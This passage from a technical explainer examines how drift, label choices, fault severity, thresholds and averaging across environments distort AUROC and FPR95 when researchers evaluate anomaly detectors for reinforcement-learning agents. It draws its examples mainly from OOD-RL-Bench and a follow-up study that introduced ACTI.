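| Lyapunov divergence | 0.901 | 0.812 | 0.589 | 0.539 |
| PEDM | 0.935 | 0.675 | 0.760 | 0.874 |

The adjusted value is fairly close to the matched-time value for the Lyapunov detector but much too low for PEDM. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the more drift raises it, the less a real fault can add. Suppose a fault added 1,000 to the step counter's score. The raw and null values would both still be 1 and the adjusted value would still be 0.5, although the detector now identifies every faulty step. Likewise, a detector with a null AUROC of 0.812 can never get an adjusted value above 0.688. Mittag and colleagues present the formula as a diagnostic for drift, to be reported next to the raw value, but rank detectors by matched-time AUROC.

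### An improvement that mostly disappeared

Drift can also distort comparisons between detectors. Mittag and colleagues followed OOD-RL-Bench with a larger study of fifteen detectors in six simulated environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. They introduced ACTI (Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility), which fits two models to clean transitions. One predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the other works backward from the next state to the current one. ACTI scores a transition by how unusual the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods is, averaged over the last 20 steps. A variant called STI does the same without the actions.

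In a pilot with a single policy and within-episode evaluation, using the actions seemed to raise AUROC by 0.09. In the main study, with matched times and ten policies per environment, the gain was still statistically significant but only 0.010. Drift may not account for the whole difference, because the pilot's single policy may also have been unrepresentative.

The study's null test suggests that drift did contribute. When Mittag and colleagues put false onset labels on clean episodes, eight of the fifteen detectors still showed a statistically significant separation between the steps labeled anomalous and the others. The eight included ACTI and PEDM but not STI, so within-episode evaluation would tend to favor ACTI over STI.

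Matching could remove real signal along with the drift. To check, the researchers divided each faulty episode and its clean twin into 25-step blocks and randomly swapped the clean and anomalous labels of whole blocks, which preserves the similarity between neighbouring steps. They did this 1,000 times and compared the resulting AUROCs with the real one. All fifteen detectors did significantly better with the true labels than with the swapped ones, so even the weakest had some real signal at matched times.

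### Drift can also hide a fault

Matched-time evaluation ensures that the two lists cover the same steps, but AUROC still compares every anomalous score with every clean score, including, for instance, step 200 of the faulty episode with step 450 of its clean twin. Drift over the episode therefore no longer inflates the AUROC, but it can still hide a real difference between the two episodes.

Suppose the fault adds 10 to the step counter's score. Each anomalous step then scores 10 more than the same step of the clean twin, so comparing the episodes step by step would reveal the fault immediately. But an anomalous step scores higher only than the clean steps that come before it, at the same step, or less than 10 steps after it. Over 334 steps, AUROC is about 0.53 and FPR95 is about 0.92, both close to guessing.

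Medical statisticians know this as a problem of covariates, which are other variables that affect a test's result, such as a patient's age. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* (2018) describes both effects. If the covariate is related to the disease, an ROC curve that pools all patients mixes the covariate's predictive power with the test's. If it is unrelated to the disease, and the curve at each value of the covariate is concave, the pooled curve lies below the covariate-adjusted one. Within-episode evaluation shows the first effect, with the time step as the covariate. Matched-time evaluation removes the link between time and label, so only the second effect remains. A modest matched-time AUROC may therefore understate how well a detector can tell a faulty step from a normal one at the same point in an episode.

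One remedy is to calculate a separate AUROC for each step and average them. With 20 faulty episodes and 20 twins, step 300 alone gives 400 pairs. For the step counter with 10 added, this average would be 1.

### Removing the drift from the scores

Mittag and colleagues chose instead to correct the scores themselves. They set aside 20 clean episodes for each policy and recorded the mean $\mu(t)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(t)$ of the raw score at every step. In a new episode, the calibrated score is

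$$z_t = \frac{|i_t - \mu(t)|}{\max(\sigma(t), \epsilon)},$$

where $i_t$ is the raw score and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The result measures how far the score is from what is normal at that step, in units of the normal spread.

If the step counter's clean scores were normally distributed around the step number with a standard deviation of 5, an added 10 would become a shift of two standard deviations at every step, and AUROC would rise from about 0.53 to 0.86. Keeping the sign of the deviation would raise it further, to 0.92, because unusually low clean scores would no longer look anomalous. But ACTI needs the absolute value because a fault can raise or lower its raw score. On a small version of the video game Breakout, the absolute deviation had an AUROC of 0.922, while the raw score and its negative were both near 0.5.

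Calibrating each step helped less than the toy example might suggest. At medium severity, it raised ACTI's matched-time AUROC by 0.009 compared with using a single mean and spread for all steps, and it brought the first alarm forward by about 16 steps. A single alarm threshold has to be set high enough to allow for the points in an episode where clean scores are highest, which is probably why drift affects delay more than ranking.

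Robotics researchers often put the same correction into the threshold. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) raises an alarm when a robot's score exceeds its usual value at that time step by more than a set margin. *Foresight* (2026) also scales the margin by the usual spread at each step. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) compares constant and time-varying thresholds. Its system monitors robots that learned from demonstrations, and its scores tend to be lowest at the start of a task. With a constant threshold, the system caught 59% of failures and wrongly flagged 13% of successful runs. With a threshold that followed the average score over time, it caught 72% and wrongly flagged 16%. With a simpler time-varying threshold, set from the spread of scores at each step separately, it caught 91% but wrongly flagged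 35%. Some of the extra detections therefore came from a more sensitive threshold rather than better separation between failures and successes.

Calibration by time step works best when events happen at about the same step in every episode, but landing times vary. If one clean flight touches down at step 250 and another at step 350, the average for step 300 mixes landers on the ground with landers in the air and describes neither well. Twenty episodes also give only a rough estimate of the spread, with a typical error of about 16% for normally distributed scores. The correction did not remove all of ACTI's drift, since ACTI was one of the eight detectors that separated false labels, but STI passed with the same calibration.

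### Faults in recordings and faults in live runs

How closely a twin matches its faulty episode depends on how the experimenter injects the fault. OOD-RL-Bench uses two methods. *Post-hoc injection* alters the recorded states of a clean episode. Mittag and colleagues use it for five faults: sensor noise, readings that drop to zero, readings shuffled in time, delayed readings, and a sudden shift in the whole range of readings. *Online injection* applies the fault while the simulator is running, and they use it for the jammed engine and three faults that alter the lander's motion.

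After post-hoc injection, the faulty episode and its twin are two versions of the same flight, so any difference in their scores comes from the alteration. The method is less realistic, though, because the policy never receives the altered readings and so can't react to them. This makes it a good model of a fault in the recording equipment but a poorer one of a fault in a sensor that the policy relies on. The shuffling fault even produces data that no sensor could, because it moves readings around within the whole period after onset, so a reading from step 450 may appear at step 170.

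Online injection lets the policy react to the fault, so the twin episodes diverge. By step 300, one lander may be tumbling while its twin sits on the pad. Mittag and colleagues say that they match such episodes by time, not by state, and that the comparison deliberately includes the fault's later consequences. A high value can therefore reflect those consequences rather than the fault itself. KDE, for example, was the best of the eight detectors on the jammed engine even though it ignores actions. It detected that the lander had ended up in an unusual state, not that the engine was jammed, and the researchers warn against reading the result as a diagnosis of the actuator.

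The divergence can also lower a value. If a fault postpones a noisy touchdown, the clean twin may have the higher scores for a while. In the larger study, Mittag and colleagues sped up the motion of Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that the agent must swing upright. The matched-time AUROC of CUSUM, the detector that keeps a running total of deviations, was 0.414, with a 95% interval from 0.409 to 0.419 across policies. Its scores were lower in the faulty episodes than in the clean ones more often than they were higher. Episodes that differed only by chance would average 0.5 over many pairs, so bad luck in a few runs doesn't explain the result.

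### Anomalous labels on steps where nothing is wrong

Labeling every step after a fault's onset as anomalous includes steps on which the fault does not act. For example, one OOD-RL-Bench fault acts only on main-engine commands, but all the other steps after onset count as anomalous too.

Suppose the fault is active on a share $p$ of the labelled steps, and a detector scores all of those above every clean step. If the remaining labelled steps look just like clean ones, AUROC is $p + (1-p)/2$. To catch 95% of the labelled steps, the detector must also flag a fraction $(0.95-p)/(1-p)$ of the inactive ones. It then flags the same fraction of clean steps, which is its FPR95. If the fault is active a quarter of the time, this flawless detector gets an AUROC of 0.625 and an FPR95 of 0.93. PEDM's results on this fault, 0.636 and 0.876, look poor but are similar, so some of the apparent difficulty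 may come from the labels. A detector can do better than the calculated values, because an active fault can also push the lander into unfamiliar states that persist after the engine stops.

In the later study, Mittag and colleagues excluded this fault from any environment where its triggering condition held on fewer than 20% or more than 80% of clean steps for any of five policies. This excluded it from LunarLander. Even within the permitted range, the same formula gives the flawless detector a score between 0.60 and 0.90.

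Other weak faults also leave some labelled states unchanged. In the fault that sets readings to zero, each of the lander's eight readings drops out independently with a probability of 0.8 times the severity. At a severity of 0.1, about 51% of the labelled states are unchanged. A transition contains two states, and both are unchanged in only about 26% of transitions, so a detector that scores transitions has a changed reading to detect more often than one that scores states. Time-series benchmarks have a similar problem. *PaAno* lists several of their flaws, including labelled anomalies that are indistinguishable from normal patterns. The experimenter knows exactly when an injected fault was active and can report those steps separately.

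### A separate threshold for every episode

In the last step, Mittag and colleagues calculate AUROC and FPR95 for each episode and its twin, then average each metric over the 20 episodes. Each episode therefore has its own FPR95 threshold.

Averaging per-episode values hides differences between episodes. For example, clean steps might score between 1 and 2 and anomalous steps between 3 and 4 in a calm flight, while in a rough flight clean steps score between 5 and 6 and anomalous steps between 7 and 8. Each flight has an AUROC of 1 and an FPR95 of 0, so the averages are also 1 and 0. But the FPR95 threshold is about 3 for the calm flight and 7 for the rough one, and no single threshold works for both. A threshold of 3 flags every clean step of the rough flight, and a threshold of 7 misses every anomalous step of the calm one.

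Pooling the scores of both flights before calculating either metric reveals the problem. If all the lists are equally long, a quarter of the pooled pairs compare an anomalous step from the calm flight with a clean step from the rough one. The clean step scores higher in every one of these pairs, so AUROC falls to 0.75. To catch 95% of the anomalous steps, the threshold has to drop to nearly 3, where it flags half of the clean steps, so FPR95 rises from 0 to 0.50.

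## How the choice of test anomalies affects the scores

When Mittag and colleagues added random noise to the lander's readings in OOD-RL-Bench, the time-series features detector had an AUROC of 0.999 and an FPR95 of 0.000. On the fault that affects only main-engine commands, the same detector had an AUROC of 0.489, slightly worse than guessing. The policy and the method of comparison were the same in both tests. A near-perfect value therefore applies to a detector and a particular fault at a particular strength, and the experimenter chooses both the fault and the strength.

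### How an experimenter builds an anomaly

An *injector* is code that turns a normal flight into a faulty one. Its main settings are the onset step and the *severity* $\sigma$, a number from 0 (no change) to 1. Each injector converts severity into its own units, such as an amount of noise, a delay in steps or the probability that an engine sticks. Setting the severity of every fault to 0.5 therefore doesn't make them equally hard to detect.

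The table lists the nine faults with the detector that had the highest matched-time AUROC on each:

| Fault | What the injector does after onset | Best detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | adds random noise to each reading, $\sigma$ times as large as the reading's normal spread | time-series features | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| Correlation break | shuffles a share $\sigma$ of the eight readings over time | time-series features | 0.999 | 0.000 |
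| Feature dropout | sets each reading to zero with probability $0.8\sigma$ | time-series features | 0.998 | 0.000 |
| Regime switch | shifts every reading by $2\sigma$ standard deviations and widens its spread | KDE | 0.997 | 0.006 |
| Dynamics scaling | multiplies every change in the state by $1+1.5\sigma$ | PEDM | 0.927 | 0.170 |
| Stuck actuator (jammed engine) | repeats a held engine command, with a probability set by $\sigma$ | KDE | 0.919 | 0.509 |
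| Gradual drift | raises the multiplier from 1 to $1+1.5\sigma$ over 200 steps | PEDM | 0.869 | 0.487 |
| Observation delay | replaces each state with the one from up to 10 steps earlier | PEDM | 0.697 | 0.846 |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | applies dynamics scaling only when the command is "main engine" | PEDM | 0.636 | 0.876 |

A paper that tested only the first four faults could report an average AUROC of 0.998. All four were made by altering a finished recording, so the policy never had to react to them.

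The table also overstates how well a detector chosen in advance would do, because it lists the best detector for each fault, selected after the results were known. PEDM, the best single detector overall, had an average AUROC of 0.874. Someone free to choose the test fault could make almost any of these detectors look good, since seven of the eight had an FPR95 below 0.13 on at least one fault. One of the seven was CUSUM, whose average AUROC over all nine faults was 0.495.

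### Faults that leave an obvious trace

Gaussian noise is easy to detect mainly because it is independent from step to step. At a severity of 0.5, the noise widens the spread of a single reading by only about 12%. If the readings are normally distributed, a detector that scores a single reading by its distance from the average would have an AUROC of about 0.54.

Comparing consecutive readings works far better. Suppose the lander's altitude normally changes by 2% of its overall spread from one step to the next. With the noise added, the typical change is about 35 times as large, and using just one change in one reading gives an AUROC of about 0.98. The time-series features detector includes step-to-step differences for all eight readings over a whole window, so an AUROC of 0.999 isn't surprising. A constant sensor error, such as a fixed offset, would leave almost all of those differences unchanged.

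Feature dropout also produces sudden jumps. For example, an altitude reading may fall to zero and recover a step later. Severity controls how often this happens. At a severity of 0.5, the injector zeroes at least one reading in about 98% of states.

Correlation break only reorders each reading's values within a flight, so their overall range stays normal. But the reordered values jump from step to step and no longer fit the other readings. For example, a lander might appear to be high in the air with its legs touching the ground.

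The regime switch fault shifts all eight readings at once. At a severity of 0.5, each reading shifts by one standard deviation and its variance doubles. A shift of that size would be unremarkable in a single reading, but Mahalanobis distance adds up the deviations of all eight. If the readings vary independently, the average score is 8 for a clean state and 24 after the switch. This fault is almost ideal for the detector because the injector sets the shift in standard deviations and the detector measures distance in nearly the same units. Mittag and colleagues expected detectors of this kind to perform almost perfectly on it.

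### Why delayed readings look normal one at a time

Observation delay replaces each state with one from a few steps earlier in the same flight. Every delayed state is therefore a real state from a normal flight, and a detector that scores states one at a time gives it the same score as it would without the delay, just a few steps later.

This limits the AUROC almost regardless of the detector. With a delay of ten steps, the anomalous list contains the scores of clean steps 156 to 489, and the matched clean list contains those of steps 166 to 499, so the lists share 324 of their 334 scores. Even if the ten remaining scores on each side were as favorable as possible, the AUROC could not exceed 0.53. Mittag and colleagues later studied fifteen detectors and measured AUROCs of 0.504 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.509 for KDE on this fault in LunarLander.

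Looking at a longer window of states helps little, because a window of delayed states is still a real sequence of states. The exceptions are the few windows that include the start of the delay, where the flight seems to jump back ten steps. The time-series features detector had an AUROC of 0.533 in OOD-RL-Bench.

The remaining clue is in the actions, which the injector doesn't delay. If the policy fires the main engine at step 300, the recorded states will show no response until step 310. PEDM can detect this because its predictions depend on the action. But when the actions at steps 290 and 300 are the same, the recorded transition is identical to one from the clean flight, so PEDM can't detect the delay. This is probably much of the reason PEDM reached only 0.697.

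The later study is evidence that actions matter. On delayed LunarLander readings, STI, the version of ACTI that ignores actions, had an AUROC of 0.517, while ACTI had about 0.68. A real delay might be easier to detect than the one in this test, because the lander would also fly differently if the policy acted on late readings.

### Faults that change the motion

Dynamics scaling makes the lander move too far at every step, and the simulator continues from the altered state. A detector could pick up the anomaly from motion that doesn't match the command or, later, from the lander being in places it would not normally be.

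Action-conditioned dynamics leaves the same traces but less often, because it acts only on main-engine commands. In the input to a detector that ignores commands, the odd movements seem to occur at random, whereas in PEDM's input they coincide with one command. The AUROC of 0.636 is low partly because the labels count the unaffected steps as anomalous, as described above.

Faults with the same name can differ between studies. In OOD-RL-Bench, action-conditioned dynamics enlarges the lander's movements, by a factor of 1.75 at a severity of 0.5. In the later study, it shrinks them, to 0.6 of their normal size at the same severity.

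### How severity changes the result

Mittag and colleagues tested PEDM on dynamics scaling at five severities, keeping everything else the same:

| Severity | Movements multiplied by | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.608 | 0.695 |
| 0.20 | 1.30 | 0.714 | 0.564 |
| 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.826 | 0.397 |
| 0.60 | 1.90 | 0.882 | 0.287 |
| 0.80 | 2.20 | 0.927 | 0.170 |

The last row matches the main result for this fault, so the published 0.927 was apparently measured on a lander that moves more than twice as far per step as it should. With a 15% change, the same detector ranks steps only a little better than guessing.

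Whether the weak result is a failure depends on what the detector is for. Haider and colleagues designed PEDM for *severe* perturbations, and a policy may well land safely with a 15% change. But an operator who wants early warning of wear would care more about the top rows of the table than the bottom one.

Gradual drift passes through all these levels in a single flight. At a severity of 0.8, the multiplier stays below 1.15 for the first 25 steps after onset, about 7% of the steps labeled anomalous. FPR95 allows a detector to miss only 5% of anomalous steps, so these nearly normal steps can lower the threshold. This may partly explain why PEDM's FPR95 was 0.487 on gradual drift but only 0.170 on dynamics scaling.

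The later study averaged results over five severity levels of each fault, and most of the LunarLander values fell. PEDM's AUROC was 0.790 on dynamics scaling and 0.729 on gradual drift, and the time-series features detector fell from 0.999 to 0.940 on correlation break. PEDM's result on observation delay rose slightly, to 0.733. The range of severities may explain the lower values, but the later study also used ten policies instead of one and added some random actions to every flight. Those changes could have lowered the values too.

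### A detector with an AUROC of 1

*Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 1.0000 for a detector used in offline RL, where a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings without acting in the environment. This training can overrate actions missing from the recordings. The paper's method, DOSER, is meant to identify such actions during training, not to monitor a running agent.

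The detector uses a *diffusion model*, a neural network trained to remove random noise from data. It adds noise to an action, uses the network to remove the noise in one step, and takes the distance between the result and the original action as the score. This distance should be small for familiar actions.

To measure detection, the researchers took 5,000 state-action pairs from D4RL, a standard collection of offline RL recordings. They made an anomalous copy of each pair by adding Gaussian noise to the action and keeping the state unchanged. They set the alarm threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on normal data, which flagged 43 of the 5,000 clean actions.

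| Noise scale | AUROC | Noisy actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9637 | 2,090 of 5,000 |
| 1.0 | 0.9980 | 168 of 5,000 |
| 5.0 | 1.0000 | 0 of 5,000 |

The paper does not report FPR95, but the counts give an upper limit for two of the rows. At noise scales of 1.0 and 5.0, the threshold caught more than 95% of the noisy actions while flagging 0.86% of the clean ones, so FPR95 was at most 0.0086. At a scale of 0.5, the same threshold missed 42% of the noisy actions despite a high AUROC of 0.96.

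The perfect value comes from a very easy test. In D4RL's simulated robot tasks, an action has one component per motor, and each component normally lies between −1 and 1. Noise with a scale of 5 would leave a given component inside that range at most about 16% of the time. For a robot with three motors, fewer than 1 noisy action in 200 would have all three components in range. Unless the researchers clipped the noisy actions, a range check would have caught nearly all of them.

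The test also resembles the detector's training. A diffusion model learns to remove Gaussian noise from real actions, and the anomalies here are real actions with Gaussian noise added. If the network removes that noise well, the distance between its input and output is roughly the amount of noise added. The score would then rise with the noise scale almost automatically, and the detector might do less well on unfamiliar actions not made by adding noise.

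In a more realistic comparison, Wang and colleagues trained the model on recordings from one dataset and tested it on recordings of the same robot from another. They report larger errors on the second dataset but give no AUROC for this comparison.

### What an easy test is good for

An easy test can reveal mistakes in the evaluation itself. If Mahalanobis distance did badly on regime switch, the most likely explanation would be a bug, such as a reversed sign or labels shifted by some number of steps. The opposite check is to set the severity to zero. In the later study, Mittag and colleagues confirmed that this reproduced the clean flights exactly, so matched-time AUROC must be 0.5. Any other value would mean that something besides the fault differs between the two lists.

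Some faults that are easy to detect also occur in practice. If a robot's main known problem is a sensor that cuts out completely, a high score on feature dropout is relevant evidence, provided the simulated dropouts resemble the real ones. It is little evidence that the detector would catch a sensor that lags or slowly loses accuracy.

Easy anomalies make it hard to tell which detector is better, because most good detectors score close to 1 on them. On the four faults that the later study used in all six environments, ACTI had an AUROC of 0.923 at the weakest strength, compared with 0.827 for PEDM and 0.780 for DEXTER. At the upper strengths, where the faults are easier to detect, the gaps shrank to about 0.01 or 0.02.

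### Checking with a simple baseline

You can check whether a test is easy by running a very simple detector on it. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.981 on regime switch but averaged only 0.649 over the nine faults. If a complicated new detector scored 0.99 on regime switch, almost all of that score could come from information the simple method already uses.

The result for the jammed engine is similar, but with lower scores. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.889, close to the best value of 0.919.

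FPR95 can still differ widely between two detectors when their AUROCs are close. On regime switch, the AUROCs of KDE and Mahalanobis distance differ by only 0.016. KDE's FPR95 on that fault was 0.006. Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of at least 0.116 on every fault, so its false-alarm rate on regime switch was at least 19 times KDE's.

A single baseline can also make an easy test look hard. In the later study, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.600 on LunarLander's correlation break, while the time-series features detector, which is also simple, had 0.940. A useful set of baselines would include at least one method that scores single states, one that measures step-to-step changes and one that checks whether the motion fits the command.

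### Choosing severities without seeing detector scores

A researcher who tries several severities and keeps the ones where a new detector does best can produce a misleading comparison without changing any data. To prevent this in the later study, Mittag and colleagues set the severities before running any detectors:

1. They ran each fault at a range of severities with a pilot policy, using 20 different starting seeds.
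2. They measured how much the fault changed the flight. For some faults this was the typical difference between the faulty states and those of the clean twin. For others, it was the mismatch between the commands and the actions the simulator carried out.
3. They fitted a curve to these measurements that could stay level or rise with severity, but not fall.
4. They chose five severities that produced roughly 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the largest effect they could achieve.

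The measurements are necessary because a higher setting doesn't always cause a bigger change. For a robot running with a regular stride, for example, a half-stride delay could alter the readings more than a full-stride delay. The researchers excluded combinations of fault and environment where the effect fell significantly as severity rose.

How obvious an anomaly looks to a person doesn't reliably predict how well a detector will identify it. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) tested detectors on Atari games, using frames from other games as anomalies. For an agent playing Asterix, a version of Mahalanobis distance designed to resist outliers classified 95.0% of states correctly when the anomalies came from Breakout, but only 46.4% when they came from Space Invaders, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.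 A person would easily recognize both as the wrong game. The detector used features from inside the agent's neural network, which may have represented Space Invaders frames much like Asterix frames. These figures are accuracies at one fixed threshold, so they can't be compared directly with AUROC.

Choosing severities this way has limits. A fault that changes the readings more isn't necessarily easier to detect, since a delay can alter every reading and still leave each state looking normal. The percentages are relative to each fault's own maximum, so 20% of the largest noise effect may be easier to detect than 20% of the largest jammed-engine effect. The procedure also sets only the strength of each fault, so the mix of faults can still be easy. The four that qualified in every environment included Gaussian noise, feature dropout and regime switch, which are three of the easiest to detect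 in OOD-RL-Bench.

### Keeping some faults out of development

Even when fault severities are fair, developers can fit a detector to the kinds of fault in a test. They might do this directly by adjusting settings until the scores improve, as Liang and colleagues did with held-out unfamiliar images. General design choices can also have this effect. Every fault in OOD-RL-Bench lasts until the end of the episode, which favors detectors that average over many steps. At a medium fault strength, averaging ACTI's scores over 20 steps instead of using them individually raised its AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969. The researchers had fixed the 20-step window in advance rather than tuning it to these results. But averaging would dilute a fault that lasted only two or three steps, and the benchmark has no fault designed to be that short.

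Mittag and colleagues warn that publishing their code and results lets later developers overfit their detectors to these faults. They recommend testing on whole families of faults that weren't used in development, so that the detector can't have been adjusted to them.

The way a developer groups faults into families matters. In OOD-RL-Bench, dynamics scaling, gradual drift and action-conditioned dynamics all multiply the lander's movements by the same kind of factor, despite their different names. A developer who tuned a detector on dynamics scaling and tested it on gradual drift would learn little about how it handles new faults. Tuning on sensor faults and testing on a jammed engine would be a stricter check.

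ACTI has not had a test of this kind. Its evaluation used faults adapted from OOD-RL-Bench, which the same researchers had built and already published results on. A new family of anomalies serves this purpose only until results on it are published, because other developers can then tune their detectors to it.

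## Averaging and comparing results across environments

Mittag and colleagues summarize each of the fifteen detectors in their later study with a single AUROC. ACTI had the highest, 0.958, and PEDM had 0.917. ACTI also had the lowest FPR95, 0.128. Each value is an average over six simulated environments, four kinds of fault at five strengths each, and ten separately trained policies per environment, or 1,200 combinations in all. These are *macro averages*, meaning every environment counts equally.

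ACTI, as described earlier, compares how likely each transition is under a forward and a backward model. Its results and those of four other detectors varied widely between environments:

| Environment | Numbers in a state | ACTI | PEDM | Time-series features | Mahalanobis | KDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 8 | 0.934 | 0.885 | 0.913 | 0.753 | 0.816 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 0.951 | 0.904 | 0.698 | 0.645 | 0.696 |
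| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.986 | 0.969 | 0.962 | 0.890 | 0.769 |
| Ant | 27 | 0.982 | 0.961 | 0.964 | 0.916 | 0.652 |
| Humanoid | 45 | 0.988 | 0.981 | 0.974 | 0.959 | 0.666 |
| Breakout | 128 | 0.909 | 0.805 | 0.879 | 0.797 | 0.693 |
| **Macro average** | | 0.958 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.827 | 0.715 |

HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid are simulated robots that learn to walk or run. A fixed random projection compressed Breakout's 1,600 pixel values into 128 numbers.

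Half of the environments in the average are walking robots, and all three were easy for both ACTI and PEDM. ACTI's lead over PEDM averages 0.015 on the robots and 0.067 on the other three environments. The two detectors would therefore look nearly equal in a study that used only walking robots, even though the gap is more than four times as large without them.

### Where ACTI's lead comes from

A high average doesn't show which part of a detector is responsible for it. To find out, Mittag and colleagues built a control called ACTI-Forward, which drops the backward model and scores a transition only by how unlikely it is under the forward model. The calibration and the 20-step averaging stay the same.

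ACTI-Forward did as well as the full version. Its AUROC was 0.002 higher, which was not statistically significant, and it had a slightly but significantly better AUPRC and a shorter detection delay. A version with only the backward model also came within 0.001 of ACTI's AUROC. Comparing the two directions, which gave ACTI its name, therefore had no measurable benefit. The researchers suggest that the calibration may already remove the prediction difficulty that the comparison was meant to cancel, and they recommend ACTI-Forward.

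Averaging over 20 steps may explain much of ACTI's lead over PEDM. It raised ACTI's AUROC by 0.040 at medium severity, and ACTI's overall lead was 0.041. Mittag and colleagues describe this averaging only for ACTI and its variants. PEDM might have come much closer with the same averaging, but the study doesn't test this.

### Why equal AUROCs can mean different things

An AUROC of 0.95 always means that 95% of the pairs are in the right order, but how impressive that is depends on the environment.

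One reason is the number of readings in a state. Suppose a fault raises every reading by half its normal spread, and the readings are independent and normally distributed. A detector that scales the $d$ readings to the same spread and adds them up has

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(0.5\sqrt{d/2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 0.64 for one reading, 0.84 for the lander's eight and 0.99 for the humanoid's 45. The fault is equally strong in each reading, but the humanoid supplies more evidence of it.

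Mahalanobis distance fits this pattern. Across the five environments with physical readings, its AUROC rises steadily with the number of readings, from 0.645 on Acrobot to 0.959 on Humanoid, though other differences between the environments may contribute to the rise. KDE, which works less well in many dimensions, does not improve with more readings.

The policy's behavior also affects how visible a fault is. In LunarLander, Acrobot and Breakout, a stuck actuator repeats the previous action with some probability. This changes nothing if the policy was going to repeat that action anyway, so much of the fault has no effect when a policy holds one command for long stretches. In the walking robots, which have continuous actions, the fault instead freezes some of the motor commands at their values from before the onset. The results use the same name for both faults, but they may not be equally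 easy to detect.

Episodes also differ in their phases and lengths across environments. A lander flies, touches down and comes to rest, so its clean scores can vary a lot over an episode, while a running robot repeats much the same stride throughout. Episodes last 500 steps in LunarLander and Acrobot and 1,000 in the other environments, and the anomaly starts a third of the way through. The blurring from ACTI's 20-step average affects 5.7% of the anomalous steps in a short episode but only 2.8% in a long one, which is within the 5% that FPR95 allows a detector to miss.

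Finally, the study's five severity levels are relative to each fault's largest effect in each environment. Mittag and colleagues warn that the levels therefore only rank the strength of one fault within one environment. A medium fault on Ant may be much larger or smaller than a medium fault on Acrobot.

Lost reward could serve as a common unit for comparing environments. In the tests where noise becomes correlated over time, Nasvytis and colleagues called the noise light, medium or strong if an agent trained with it earned about 1%, 25% or 50% less than an agent in an undisturbed environment. Detection still wasn't equally hard across environments. With light noise, DEXTER's AUROC was 0.81 on Cartpole (a pole-balancing task), 0.74 on Acrobot and 0.67 on Reacher (a simulated robot arm). With medium noise, Acrobot had the highest value of the three, 0.96. Lost reward also measures the harm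 done by the noise, which is present from the start, rather than by the change in its correlation, which the detector has to find. In one set of tests the unit didn't work at all, because adding noise to Acrobot's underlying state tended to raise the agent's reward, and the researchers left those tests out.

### What an average can hide

An average AUROC of 0.959, almost the same as ACTI's 0.958, can come from ten tests at 0.959 or from nine at 0.999 and one at 0.600. In the second case, if all the tests are the same size, 98% of the wrongly ordered pairs come from the test at 0.600, and an operator who faces the fault in that test has a detector only a little better than guessing.

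ACTI's results are not that uneven across environments, since the lowest value is 0.909. But each environment's value is also an average, taken over 20 combinations of fault and strength, so it could hide a weak result in the same way.

Detectors with nearly equal averages can have quite different weaknesses. The time-series features detector had an average AUROC of 0.898 and DEXTER+C had 0.900, but DEXTER+C scored much higher on Acrobot (0.848 to 0.698) and lower on Breakout (0.791 to 0.879). These averages would be almost no help to someone choosing between the two for a particular robot. Publishing the lowest result next to the average, or the full table as Mittag and colleagues do, makes such weaknesses visible.

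### Which tests entered the average

Six environments and nine kinds of fault make 54 possible pairs. Mittag and colleagues checked the severity settings of each pair before running any detector, and 39 pairs qualified. Only four faults qualified in all six environments: Gaussian noise, feature dropout, regime switch and stuck actuator. The main average uses the 24 pairs that involve these four faults.

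| | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Qualified and in the main average | 24 |
| Qualified but reported separately | 15 |
| Did not qualify | 15 |
| **Total** | **54** |

Using the same four faults in every environment keeps differences in the fault list from affecting the comparison. If LunarLander's value included delayed readings and Humanoid's didn't, Humanoid would look easier simply because its faults were easier to detect.

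The average leaves out observation delay and action-conditioned dynamics, the two hardest faults in OOD-RL-Bench. Each failed to qualify in four of the six environments. Delay failed because a longer delay sometimes changed the readings less than a shorter one. The average also leaves out dynamics scaling and gradual drift, because their high severities made the simulations of the walking robots numerically unstable. The researchers originally required at least six faults per environment, but lowered the minimum to four when the checks showed that six was unachievable. They made this change before seeing any detector's results.

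The 15 pairs reported separately were much harder. PEDM's AUROC averaged about 0.79 on them, compared with 0.917 on the pairs in the main average, and about 0.87 over all 39 qualified pairs. ACTI's results on the separate pairs ranged from 0.630, for action-conditioned dynamics on Acrobot, to about 0.99, for correlation break on Humanoid and Breakout.

The ranking of detectors also changed. On delayed readings in Breakout, DEXTER+C had the highest AUROC, 0.720, although it came seventh in the main average. PEDM came fourth in the main average but scored only 0.540 on this test. There are no results for the 15 pairs that didn't qualify, so a detector's performance on them could be better or worse than any of these averages.

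### Pooling scores from different environments

Mittag and colleagues calculate AUROC separately in each environment and average the values. A researcher could instead combine the scores from all environments and calculate a single *pooled* AUROC. The pooled value can be far too low or far too high as a measure of how well a detector works within each environment.

Different score scales can make it too low. Like the calm and rough flights described earlier, two perfectly separated environments have a pooled AUROC of only 0.75 if every score in one is higher than every score in the other and all the lists are equally long. With $K$ such environments, the pooled value is

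$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2K},$$

so a detector that is perfect in each of six environments would have a pooled AUROC of only 0.58. Its pooled FPR95 would be 0.83, because a threshold low enough for the lowest-scoring environment flags every clean step in the other five.

Real detectors can have scales this different. The average Mahalanobis score of a clean state is roughly the number of readings, so it is about 8 for the lander and 45 for the humanoid. As calculated earlier, a lander in the middle of a regime switch averages about 24 if its readings are independent. So a humanoid walking normally would usually score as more anomalous than a lander with a serious fault.

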